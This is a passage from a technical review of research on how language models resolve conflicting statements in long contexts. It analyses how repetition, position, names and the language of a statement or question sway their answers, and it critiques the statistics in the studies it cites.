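The reply is much less convincing for position. When the needles are together at the start of the text, the odds ratio for third place compared with first in Gemma-2-9b is 0.12 by probability and 51.4 in written answers, so the model avoids the last needle by one method and strongly favors it by the other. For second place in Qwen2.5-32B, the ratios are 7.86 by probability and 0.17 in written answers. The methods also disagree about a name on the geography question, where Llama-3.3-70B favors Fyrundell over Dralveth by probability (2.20) but disfavors it in writing (0.59). All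 six ratios are statistically significant. Either method can thus support a claim that models favor repeated statements, but a claim about which position a particular model favors may hold for only one method.

### The dispute over probabilities and prompts

The argument for using probabilities comes largely from research on what models have learned about grammar. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, distinguished two ways of testing this. A researcher can check whether "are" has a higher probability than "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The second test also requires the model to report what it has learned.

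Hu and Levy tested six models and found that measuring probabilities directly generally gave results similar to or better than prompting. The two measurements also diverged more as the prompts became less like ordinary word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a poor answer to a prompt does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge, and they suggested a possible parallel with the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does with it.

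*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) repeated the comparison with 21 open models of up to 405 billion parameters. It used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, and checked whether the sentence a model gave the higher probability was also the one it chose when asked. Both methods were fairly accurate, but they often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when judged by probabilities, and the larger ones did better when prompted. This weakens the case for treating probabilities as the truer measure in large models.

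Kurfalı and Östling cite both studies in support of using probabilities, but the studies are only loosely comparable to this case. They prompt a model to judge language, whereas the question about Xaltruvia is about the content of a text. The model generates a written "Fyrundell" from its probabilities, one token at a time, so the answer is not a report on them.

Schuster and colleagues also cite Hu and Levy as a reason not to use written answers. But in the prompted tests of both studies, the model often had to choose between options 1 and 2, and the researchers compared the probabilities of those two digits, which is almost the same as comparing the probabilities of A and B. If the criticism of prompting applies to conflicting statements at all, it also applies to lettered options.

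Other researchers have argued for scoring the written answer. Wang and colleagues asked six models multiple-choice questions and compared the most probable first letter with the option each model chose in its written answer. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed in as many as 66.2% of answers to survey questions. Some replies began with a word such as "Sure", and others were refusals. The probabilities were also easy to sway. When the prompt included the sample answer "C", the most probable letter for Llama2-70b-Chat was C about 85% of the time, though its written choices were more evenly spread. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Wang and several of the same researchers found that written answers were more robust to changes in the questions, and warned strongly against relying on the first token alone.

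Those models are old, and the problem seems smaller in the ones Schuster and colleagues used. In a check with 100 prompts, all 13 models replied with a single letter every time. Under greedy decoding, a model always writes its most probable token, so the letter it writes must also be the option with the highest probability. The check does not show whether the model would give the same date of birth in its own words.

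Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, also compared probabilities with written text, using tests of whether models refer to people with the right pronouns. They converted three existing tests so that each could use either method, and found that the two methods gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases. Schuster and colleagues cite this as further evidence against written answers, but it counts equally against probabilities. People who read 2,400 of the generated texts also found behavior that the automatic methods had missed, such as avoiding pronouns altogether. Similarly, a warning that two sources disagree shows up only if the model is free to write it.

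The disagreement also appears on questions without a fixed set of answers. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compares the probability that four models assigned to human-written replies with how closely the models' own replies resembled them. Llama-3.2-3B was clearly better than Qwen2.5-3B by the first measure, but there was no difference by the second. The paper concludes that neither measure can replace the other, though it covers only four models and one test set.

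In tests with conflicting needles, the choice between scoring written answers and scoring probabilities should depend on the claim being tested. Written answers are better evidence of what a user would be told, including whether the user would learn of the conflict. Probabilities are better for detecting a small influence that rarely changes the answer. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of scoring might have given different results.

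Researchers may be unable to score closed commercial models by probability. To score Xaltruvia's capitals this way, they need the model's probability for each name they specify, including names it would not have written. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI removed access to these probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models. Kurfalı and Östling could not get the probabilities they needed from OpenAI either, so they scored GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano only on written answers. Those scores are comparable with the open models' written-answer scores, which appear in an appendix, but not with the main results for the open models, which used a different scoring method.

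The 2026 experiment avoids this problem by scoring all 12 models, open and closed, on what they wrote. This also suits models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their reasoning differs from one prompt to the next and comes before the name, so the probability of the name directly after the question is a poor guide to their answer. Östling and Kurfalı set such models to their lowest level of reasoning.

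## Measuring the effect of repetition, position and wording

Scoring the answers shows which name a model chose in each haystack, but not why. A model may have chosen Fyrundell because the text repeated the name, because it came last, or because the model favors that spelling, and all of these vary from one haystack to the next. Kurfalı and Östling separated these influences by analyzing each model's choices separately with conditional logistic regression, a statistical method for choices among a fixed set of options.

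### How the regression works

Each haystack is one choice among three needles. The regression gives each needle a score, s, by adding up one number for each of its properties: its number of copies, its place in the order, and its name. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, which turns them into probabilities:

P(needle 1) = exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)]

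A computer searches for the numbers that make the model's recorded choices as probable as possible.

Exponentiating turns sums into products, so each of a needle's properties multiplies its weight, exp(s). The reference values, which here are one copy, first place and the name Dralveth, leave the weight unchanged. Any other value multiplies it by a fixed factor, its odds ratio. A needle's probability is its share of the total weight.

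For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the odds ratio for five copies of a needle is 63.05. If the needle's two rivals have one copy each and are otherwise equal, the weights are 63.05, 1 and 1, and the probability that the model chooses the repeated needle is 63.05 / 65.05, or about 97%. Without any effect of repetition, it would be 33%, so an odds ratio of 63 makes the needle about three times as likely to be chosen, not 63 times. For Llama-3.3-70B, the odds ratio is only 2.34, which gives 2.34 / 4.34, or about 54%. If one of the rivals had two copies, which have an odds ratio of 26.42 in Llama-3.1-8B, that model's 97% would fall to 70%.

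These percentages estimate how often such a needle would win across many haystacks. They do not measure how strongly the model favors it in any one haystack, because the regression uses only the winner. A name that wins with a 34% share counts as much as one that wins with 99%.

The three needles in a haystack always have the same layout, question and surrounding article, so these shared properties cannot have odds ratios of their own. If putting the needles at the end multiplied all three weights by four, the total would also be four times as large and no probability would change. But a shared property can change how much another property matters. For example, being third might raise a needle's odds near the end of a text and lower them near the beginning. The regression represents this with an interaction, an extra factor that applies only when two properties occur together.

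The following example uses the odds ratios for Llama-3.1-8B when the needles are placed together at the start of an unrelated article and the question is about the capital. The factor of 0.61 is the interaction between third position and five copies.

| Needle | Weight | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fyrundell, first, one copy | 0.42 | 19% |
| Dralveth, second, one copy | 1.45 | 65% |
| Zequarith, third, five copies | 63.05 × 0.12 × 0.08 × 0.61 = 0.37 | 16% |

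Zequarith ranks last despite having five copies, because Llama-3.1-8B tends not to choose that name or needles in that position. The 63.05 applies only to a needle that comes first in a group at the start of an unrelated article, and the interactions change the figure for needles anywhere else.

Kurfalı and Östling tested whether the interactions were worth including by using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a regression fits and adds a penalty for every number it estimates. Lower values are better. Including the interactions lowered the AIC for every language model, even though the regression then estimated 40 numbers instead of 6. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AIC fell from 2,544 to 1,999. The AIC values for the eight open models imply that the regression with interactions gives the needle the language model chose a probability of 49% to 59% on (geometric) average,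 compared with 33% for guessing, so much about the choices remains unexplained. All the haystacks also come from six articles and three names, so even a statistically significant effect may be specific to that material.

### Repetition

The table gives the odds ratios at the reference values. Odds ratios in parentheses are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The results for the two OpenAI models at the bottom come from written answers, and the rest come from probabilities.

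| Model | Two copies | Five copies | Second place | Third place | Fyrundell | Zequarith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.86 | 21.19 | 3.63 | (0.77) | 0.42 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.04 | 5.64 | (0.78) | (1.02) | (0.79) | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.48 | 8.00 | 7.86 | 6.23 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 14.83 | 25.89 | (0.83) | 0.12 | (0.94) | (0.96) |
| Gemma-2-27b | 3.33 | 7.66 | 2.20 | (1.45) | 1.48 | (0.99) |
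| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.79 | 12.29 | 4.22 | (0.97) | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.42 | 63.05 | (1.45) | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.63 | 2.34 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 2.20 | (1.05) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | (1.51) | 9.96 | 0.03 | 0.31 | (0.79) | (0.89) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.38 | 28.39 | 0.07 | 3.43 | (1.03) | 0.71 |

Repetition raised the odds of choosing the repeated statement in every model, though for two copies in GPT-4.1-nano the increase could be due to chance. The effect varied greatly between models and was not consistently related to model size. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, most of the gain came with the second copy. In Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o-mini, two copies raised the odds more than five did. Kurfalı and Östling give no confidence intervals, so these reversals may be noise, but the results don't support a rule that each further copy adds the same amount.

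Layout changed the effect of repetition less than might be expected. Of the 96 interactions between copies and layout in the open models, 24 were statistically significant, 10 of them in Qwen2.5-3B. Some were large, though. In Llama-3.1-8B, spreading the needles evenly multiplied the odds ratio of 63.05 by 0.31, reducing it to about 20. The surrounding text also changed the effect of repetition. In Gemma-2-9b, a related article cut the odds ratio for five copies from 25.89 to about 8, while in Llama-3.3-70B, a related article raised it from 2.34 to about 5. These changes could be due to the articles' subject or to something else about them.

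One set of written answers, from Llama-3.2-3B, does not fit the pattern. Its odds ratio for five copies is 62.6 in the reference layout, but each of the six other layouts multiplies that by about 0.001 or less, which would make repetition a disadvantage. Only two of the six multipliers are statistically significant. Estimates this extreme usually arise when some combination of properties almost always produces the same answer or has almost no data, so they are weak evidence of a real reversal.

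Repetition can also change a model's answer when the repeated text is paraphrased. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, along with web documents on both sides. In one test, four models received either different documents or paraphrases of a single document, all opposing the model's initial answer. The paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models. For Llama-3.1-70B, they changed it in 69.8% of cases, compared with 62.9% for different documents. But when an answer changed, it took more paraphrases than different documents to change it (an average of 1.67 compared with 1.27 for the same model), so each paraphrase was probably less persuasive than a new document. Because the questions are real, the models' memory also affects their answers. Schuster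 and colleagues found that repetition can weaken a model's preference for a more credible source.

### Position and layout

The effect of position differs between models. When the needles are placed together at the start, Qwen2.5-32B favors second and third place over first, while Llama-3.3-70B favors first place over both. Four of the eight open models significantly favor second place over first, but only one favors third.

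The layout can reverse these preferences. In Llama-3.1-8B, the odds ratio for third place is 0.12 when the needles are together at the start. When they are near the end and 5% of the text apart, an interaction multiplies this by 114.27, to about 13.7. For needles with equal names and numbers of copies, the probability of choosing the third rises from about 5% to 89%. The model chose the third needle less often than that, in 69.7% of the haystacks with the second layout, probably because a rival often had more copies or a favored name. Gemma-2-27b chose it in 96% of them.

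The same multiplication gives the odds of third place against first in each of the open models, for four of the seven layouts:

| Model | Start, together | Evenly spread | End, together | End, 5% apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.77 | 6.0 | 24.5 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.23 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.12 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 7.8 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 1.45 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 40.7 |
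| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 1.3 |

The table helps explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. The abstract lists a strong and consistent bias toward recency, meaning toward later statements, but the results section denies a general recency effect. All eight models favor the third needle over the first in the last column, which fits the abstract, but only Qwen2.5-32B clearly does so in the first column, which fits the results section. Coming last seems to help a needle most when it is near the question and some text separates it from the other needles. In his 2026 talk, Kurfalı agreed with the results section, saying that there is no universal rule but that needles at the end usually do well.

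In the written answers, Gemma-2-27b's odds of third place against first in the last layout are about 0.03, compared with 40.7 by probability. This gap is hard to reconcile with the two methods agreeing on the needle in 89.0% of that model's haystacks, since a seventh of them use this layout. Unless the replies that named several needles came mostly from this layout, the places may have been numbered differently in one of the two analyses. The same problem might explain why the methods disagree so sharply about third place in Gemma-2-9b. The estimates of position from written answers therefore deserve less trust than those of repetition.

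Both OpenAI models, for which only written answers are available, strongly disfavor the needle in second place in the reference layout. GPT-4o-mini favors the one in third place in that layout, with an odds ratio of 3.43, but spreading the needles evenly multiplies that odds ratio by 0.01.

Studies of other tasks have more often found that models favor whatever comes first. Naphade's models favored evidence at the start of the list of documents. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that summaries of several news articles resembled the first article most. One possible reason is that these models process text from left to right. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (2025), Salvatore, Wang and Zhang trained small models to recall lists of items. A left-to-right model recalled the first items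 almost perfectly and tended to begin with them. T5, which reads its input in both directions at once, showed no such advantage. But the Qwen, Gemma and Llama models all work from left to right, so this design cannot explain why they differ.

### Names and questions

The invented names themselves affected the models' choices. For the question about the capital, Llama-3.1-8B disfavored Zequarith, with an odds ratio of 0.08 compared with Dralveth, while Qwen2.5-3B favored it, with a ratio of 1.70. Each ratio compares two names, so the 0.08 could reflect a bias toward Dralveth as much as a bias against Zequarith. Names with more tokens are also at a disadvantage, which may explain part of the effect.

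Token length cannot be the whole explanation, because the preferences change with the question. Multiplying the odds ratios for the capital by the interactions gives the following values:

| Model and name | Capital | Treaty | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Fyrundell | 0.42 | 2.3 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Zequarith | 0.36 | 0.96 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-9b, Zequarith | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Fyrundell | 0.42 | 0.49 | 2.4 |

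Qwen2.5-3B prefers Fyrundell to Dralveth as the name of a treaty, but prefers Dralveth as the name of a capital or a genus. The preference must therefore depend on how the name fits the question, or on something else about the question and its articles. Some strings may look more like the names of treaties in the training data, but nobody has tested this.

Kurfalı and Östling suggest that, in specialized fields, such preferences could lead a model to overlook important information because a term is uncommon. Their results make this conceivable, but this experiment did not compare rare terms with common ones, since all its names are equally unknown.

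### Other names, real countries and other models

Kurfalı and Östling ran the versions with other names and real countries on four of the models. The odds ratios for five copies stayed high throughout:

| Model | Original names | New names | New names, currency and football | Real countries, Eurovision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.29 | 27.55 | 21.98 | 56.09 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 25.89 | 21.19 | 4.67 | 23.10 |
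| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.00 | 10.54 | 12.51 | 45.52 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 10.85 | 9.08 | 7.65 | 9.72 |

All 16 values are statistically significant. Repetition had a strong effect even when the options were France, Sweden and Italy, so the effect isn't limited to meaningless words. This result does not show that repetition would outweigh a fact the model had learned well, because models trained before the 2025 contest could not have learned who won.

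Preferences for position were also fairly stable within each model. With the needles together at the start, Gemma-2-9b disfavored third place in all four versions, with odds ratios between 0.08 and 0.19, while Qwen2.5-32B favored it each time. With the real countries, Qwen2.5-32B's odds ratio for third place rose to 37.35. Moving the needles near the end and apart multiplied this by 0.02, which changed a strong preference for third place into a slight preference against it. The new names also produced preferences. Gemma-2-9b had no clear preference for or against Vrenzalik as a capital but favored it over Fenvirox as a currency, with an odds ratio of 3.18.

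The figures for GPT-4.1-nano need caution because the paper prints two different sets of results for this model with the original names. The odds ratios for two copies and for second place are 1.51 and 0.03 in one set, and 8.57 and 0.53 in the other. The values for five copies are close (9.96 and 10.85), so the main conclusion about repetition holds with either set.

Stable habits within a model do not make one model a good guide to another. To compare them, Kurfalı and Östling went back to the normalized probabilities of the three names and measured how far apart two models were on each haystack. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If one model gives the names the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the other gives q₁, q₂ and q₃, the divergence of p from q is

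D(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + p₃ log(p₃/q₃)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Because D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) usually differ, the researchers added them to get a symmetrized divergence. With natural logarithms, this is 0.55 for two models with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, 0.3, 0.5. It is 4.91 for two models that each give 0.9 to a different name and 0.05 to each of the other two.

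The average divergence across haystacks was 1.03 among the three Llama models, 1.10 between the two Gemma models, and 3.09 among the three Qwen2.5 models. Models from the same family therefore behaved similarly in some families but not in others. Similar size was no better a predictor of similar behavior, with averages of 1.72 for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 1.94 for the smallest models, and 2.56 for those with about 30 billion. Several of these groups contain only one pair of models. A few haystacks can also dominate an average, because the divergence has no upper limit and grows very large when one model gives almost no probability to a name that the other favors.

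Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B are the closest pair that Kurfalı and Östling single out, with a divergence of 0.79, although they come from different model families. Their odds ratios are also similar. Both models respond strongly to repetition, and both disfavor the third position when the needles are at the start of the text but favor it when the needles are spread out.

### When the latest statement is right

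Nothing in the Xaltruvia texts indicates that one statement is newer than another. In many real documents, though, a later statement replaces an earlier one, and the user wants the latest value. Older memories can disrupt the recall of newer ones, an effect psychologists call proactive interference. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) adapted psychologists' experiments on this effect to language models. They gave each model a stream of updates to as many as 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", with up to 400 successive values for each, and asked for the latest values.

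Accuracy fell toward zero roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. With few updates, most wrong answers were older values of the same category, often the ones just before the last. With more updates, the wrong answers came from further back, and values that appeared nowhere in the text became more common. Instructions to forget the earlier updates helped only slightly. The length of the text was not the main cause. When it stayed fixed and only the number of categories in the question changed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two categories to less than 5% with 46.

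Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the latest value. All 39 did better on the first. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was about 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. The gap varied widely between models. On a combined score for all the lengths, with a maximum of about 188, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for latest values. GPT-5 scored 186.4 and 99.2, and OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0. Some of these scores look doubtful, because GPT-5 and o1 have identical scores for first values even though, with 300 values per category, GPT-5 recalled only 38% of first values and o1 recalled all of them. The finding that every model did better on the first value is more reliable than any exact score.

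Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, included newer models and asked for one value at a time. In one test, an identifier changed 256 times, and the text later mentioned an old value again, marked as obsolete. GPT-4o gave an old value for 32 of 36 such texts, even when it could reason briefly first. It answered correctly for all 36 texts of similar length without competing updates. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors in either condition, and DeepSeek V4 Pro made two errors on the texts with updates. GPT-5 did much worse in Chattaraj and Raj's study, possibly because it had to track many categories at once.

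Guo and colleagues also tested position with matched pairs of dialogues. Both versions contained the same old value, explicitly marked as outdated, but in one it was nearer the question. Despite the label, moving the value closer raised the rate at which the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave one in either version.

The researchers found signs that the current value was still available inside models that answered with an old one. They trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B. When the model answered with an old value, the classifier still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. The researchers explain the errors in terms of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Like the regression above, attention exponentiates scores and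 divides each result by the total. If one current value and four old ones all have equal scores, the current value gets only a fifth of the attention.

A similar process might explain the effect of repetition on conflicting needles. Five copies of one name could receive five times as much attention as a single copy of another. The odds ratios cannot confirm this, because the regression uses only which name the model chose, and a small advantage in attention could decide that nearly every time. But Guo and colleagues did show that attention affects the answer. When they shifted it toward the current value, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 41.7% to 88.6%. Their program had to be given the right value in advance, so this is not a practical remedy.

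Newer models still fail when the updates depend on one another. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 places, and asked which item was in a certain place at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, while nine of Claude's other attempts ran out of space. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the final contents. The failures are poor evidence that these models favor older statements, because the task requires tracing a long chain of moves and one slip makes the answer wrong.

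Position also matters less in newer models when the text contains a single right answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hid one relevant document among 20 and moved it through five positions. In English, GPT-5.2's results at its best and worst positions differed by 2.1 percentage points, compared with more than 20 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in a similar 2023 test. The results of DeepSeek's models varied even less by position when the models reasoned at length.

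Position could have more influence on a choice between conflicting needles than it had in the tests by Li and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues. In those tests, the model can use the content or order of the text to find the right answer. The Xaltruvia text has no such clues, so even a slight preference for a position or a repeated name could decide the answer.

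## Swapping the language of two statements

The regression for Xaltruvia combines results from many haystacks to separate the influence of a name from that of its position. Östling and Kurfalı measured the influence of language more directly. They built pairs of haystacks that were identical except that two conflicting statements swapped languages, and checked whether the answer changed.

Their printed example concerns the invented band Cinderfax. In one haystack, an English article names John Delcroft as the band's original lead vocalist and a Chinese article names John Ashwren. In the other, the Delcroft article is in Chinese and the Ashwren article is in English. (The experiment itself did not use the surname Ashwren.) All the other articles keep their language and their order. Two such haystacks form a **contrastive pair**, and asking about both of them in the same language makes one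 trial. A trial can end in four ways:

| Outcome | Delcroft in English, Ashwren in Chinese | Delcroft in Chinese, Ashwren in English |
|---|---|---|
| English wins | Delcroft | Ashwren |
| Chinese wins | Ashwren | Delcroft |
| Same surname | Delcroft (or Ashwren) | Delcroft (or Ashwren) again |
| Retrieval failure | Neither name in at least one of the two answers | |

A language wins only if the model gives the name from that language's article both times. If the model gives the same surname both times, something outweighed the language, but not necessarily the name. Delcroft also stays in the same sentence, article and part of the haystack, and any of these could explain the choice. Answers that give both names fit none of the four outcomes, but no model gave more than 23 such answers out of 2,400 at the shortest or the longest length.

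Östling and Kurfalı discard the trials without a winner and compare how often each language won. Swapping the languages replaces two whole articles, which could change a close choice by accident. Such accidents should help both languages equally, so the researchers use a binomial test to check whether the wins are split more unevenly than the tosses of a fair coin would be. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, Chinese beat German 20 times and lost 6 times in haystacks of 25,000 words. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 0.9% of the time, well below the usual 5% limit for significance. But when ten pairs of languages are tested, the chance that at least one gives such a split is much higher. The Bonferroni correction therefore multiplies the probability by the number of tests. Even with only ten tests, the result is about 9%, which is not significant. In OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, English beat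 Russian 93 to 4, which is significant under any such correction, since a fair coin would give so uneven a split less than once in 10²² attempts.

### How often language matters

According to the paper, factors other than language determined the choice in at least 90% of cases. This figure is wrong because of an arithmetic error. Östling and Kurfalı multiply 240 contrastive pairs by five question languages to get 1,200 as the largest possible number of wins for two languages. But the 240 pairs are spread over all ten combinations of languages, so each combination has only 24 pairs and 24 × 5 = 120 trials.

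The paper's tables confirm the lower number. They list 2,400 answers per model for the bilingual conflicting haystacks at each length. Each trial uses two answers, so there are 1,200 trials across all ten combinations. No combination has more than 104 wins, which would be unlikely if the maximum were 1,200. The current version of the paper still contains the error.

The highest count at 25,000 words is 97 wins out of 120 trials (81%), for English and Russian in GPT-5-mini. The following table shows each language's wins in each model at that length, and the total as a share of the model's 1,200 trials.

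| Model | Country | Chinese | German | English | Russian | Turkish | All wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | US | 81 | 148 | 273 | 67 | 80 | 649 | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | US | 105 | 158 | 221 | 38 | 113 | 635 | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | US | 167 | 67 | 54 | 36 | 154 | 478 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | US | 156 | 94 | 64 | 51 | 112 | 477 | 40% |
| Command R7B | Canada | 80 | 69 | 102 | 95 | 91 | 437 | 36% |
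| Gemma-3-27B | US | 142 | 52 | 83 | 37 | 83 | 397 | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | China | 109 | 106 | 73 | 4 | 97 | 389 | 32% |
| Ministral-8B | France | 119 | 58 | 68 | 41 | 88 | 374 | 31% |
| GLM-4-9B | China | 115 | 51 | 39 | 12 | 55 | 272 | 23% |
| Gemma-3-4B | US | 71 | 60 | 52 | 9 | 40 | 232 | 19% |
| Mistral-Nemo | France | 57 | 24 | 63 | 13 | 26 | 183 | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | China | 64 | 16 | 25 | 0 | 14 | 119 | 10% |

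On average, the answer followed the language in 32% of trials. In haystacks of 1,000 words the average was 42%, and the models ranged from 16% (Gemma-3-27B) to 60% (GPT-5-mini). Some of the low shares at 25,000 words come from retrieval failures. Yi-1.5-9B gave neither name in 1,316 of its 2,400 answers, so at most 542 of its trials could have had a name in both answers. The answer followed the language in at least 22% of the trials that did.

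A win does not always reflect a preference, however, because a model that chose between the two statements at random would follow the same language twice in half of its trials. GPT-5.2's share of 54% is close to that, but random choice would also split the wins about evenly between the languages, whereas English won 273 of GPT-5.2's trials and lost only 29.

Russian lost more trials than it won in all 12 models. Chinese won more than it lost in ten, though narrowly in Command R7B (80 to 78). The two exceptions were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which favored English. In GPT-5-nano, the smallest model of the same family, English by contrast won 54 trials and lost 133, while Turkish won 154 and lost 22.

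### Bias against Russian, or difficulty reading it

A model might avoid the Russian statement because it has trouble finding names in Russian text. The control haystacks, whose two statements agree, help to check this. The table below gives results at 25,000 words. It shows how many of the 12 Russian controls each model answered correctly when asked in English and in Russian. It also shows how many trials the Russian statement won and lost, and its share of the wins for different question languages.

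| Model | Controls, English question | Controls, Russian question | Trials won and lost | Share won, Russian question | Share won, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12 | 12 | 67–213 | 67% | 9–20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 12 | 38–282 | 60% | 0–5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 12 | 36–165 | 36% | 5–19% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12 | 12 | 37–191 | 84% | 0–8% |
| Ministral-8B | 12 | 12 | 41–185 | 89% | 0–2% |
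| Command R7B | 12 | 12 | 95–166 | 100% | 2–27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 12 | 51–216 | 96% | 0–2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 12 | 4–181 | 16% | 0–2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 8 | 8 | 12–104 | 31% | 0–12% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7 | 10 | 9–121 | 56% | 0% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 4 | 9 | 13–62 | 87% | 0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0 | 1 | 0–24 | 0% | 0% |

Seven models answered nearly all of these controls correctly, yet Russian still lost most of its trials in each of them, so difficulty reading Russian is not a good explanation for their results. Kurfalı concluded in his talk that capability and bias are separable, and their results support this. The paper goes further and describes nearly all the models as accurate on Russian text, which is too generous because the other five had weak control results. Yi-1.5-9B found almost nothing in Russian, so its lack of Russian wins is not evidence of bias at this length. Qwen3-4B is a mixed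 case. It answered all 12 controls correctly when the question was in Russian, but Russian won only 16% of the decided trials with Russian questions.

Results from the shortest haystacks strengthen the case for bias. At 1,000 words, each model answered 600 questions about conflicting haystacks in a single language, 120 of them about Russian text. Yi-1.5-9B failed most often, 29 times. Even if all 29 failures had involved Russian text, it would have found a name in 91 of its 120 Russian attempts. But in bilingual haystacks of the same length, it gave the name from the Russian statement in 22 trials and the name from the other statement in 301. At least in short texts, even the models with weak controls seem to pass over Russian statements that they could usually have found.

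### The language of the question

The last two columns of the table show a second influence, the language of the question. Llama-3.1-8B almost never chose the Russian statement when the question was in another language, but chose it in 96% of the decided trials when the question was in Russian. In 55 of the 60 combinations of model and language, the language had its highest share of wins when the question was in that language.

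Adding up wins across question languages can hide strong preferences. Östling and Kurfalı describe Command R7B as having an almost flat distribution over languages, and its totals range only from 69 to 102 wins. But English won every decided trial it took part in when the question was in English, and Russian did the same when the question was in Russian. The totals look even because the researchers asked equally often in all five languages. A company whose users all write in English would see a strong bias toward English.

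The language of the question cannot explain why Russian loses overall, because its influence is balanced between any two languages. For each pair, one set of questions is in the first language, one is in the second, and three are in other languages. When the question was in Chinese and the statements were in German and Russian, for instance, neither statement had the advantage of matching the question's language.

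Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, used more realistic material and found that the language of the question strongly influenced which statement a model chose. They collected facts that appear in the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali edition of Wikipedia but not in the English one. They then had a language model add a conflicting version to the English article, with a different name, date, number or other detail. The model under test received both articles in random order, and only the language of the question changed. To limit the role of memory, they kept only facts from after each model's training and questions that it could not answer unaided.

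All eight models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the original fact 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in the language of the article that contained it than when asked in English. Ki and colleagues also tested the reverse, with the original fact in the English article and the conflicting version in the other. GPT-5.5 then gave the original fact 76.5% of the time when asked in English and 20.4% when asked in the other language. The study's main statistical test, McNemar's, is like the binomial test above in that it counts only the cases where the two questions led to different results.

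The experiment included a control for whether the models could use foreign-language evidence. When the English article lacked the fact, the five closed models generally found it in the other article, whatever the language of the question. They mostly stopped using foreign-language evidence when evidence in the user's language contradicted it. The three small open models were less reliable, with differences of 12 to 18 points even without a conflict.

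Fine-tuning nearly removed the effect in those open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference fell from 63.0 points to 1.5. But the training rewarded answers that gave the original fact, so Ki and colleagues had to know in advance which article was right. A model trained this way may not have learned to treat two equally credible articles alike.

The language of the question still mattered in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where one of the two conflicting documents was true and the model might already have known the answer. On questions about people, places and other entities, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 50% to 66%, depending on what it already knew, when the question was in the language of the true document, and 12% to 29% when it was in the language of the false one.

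In both of these studies, questions about two conflicting documents are always in the language of one of the documents. Unlike Östling and Kurfalı's study, they therefore can't show whether a language does well or badly in general, which requires questions in a third language too.

### An estimate for all the models together

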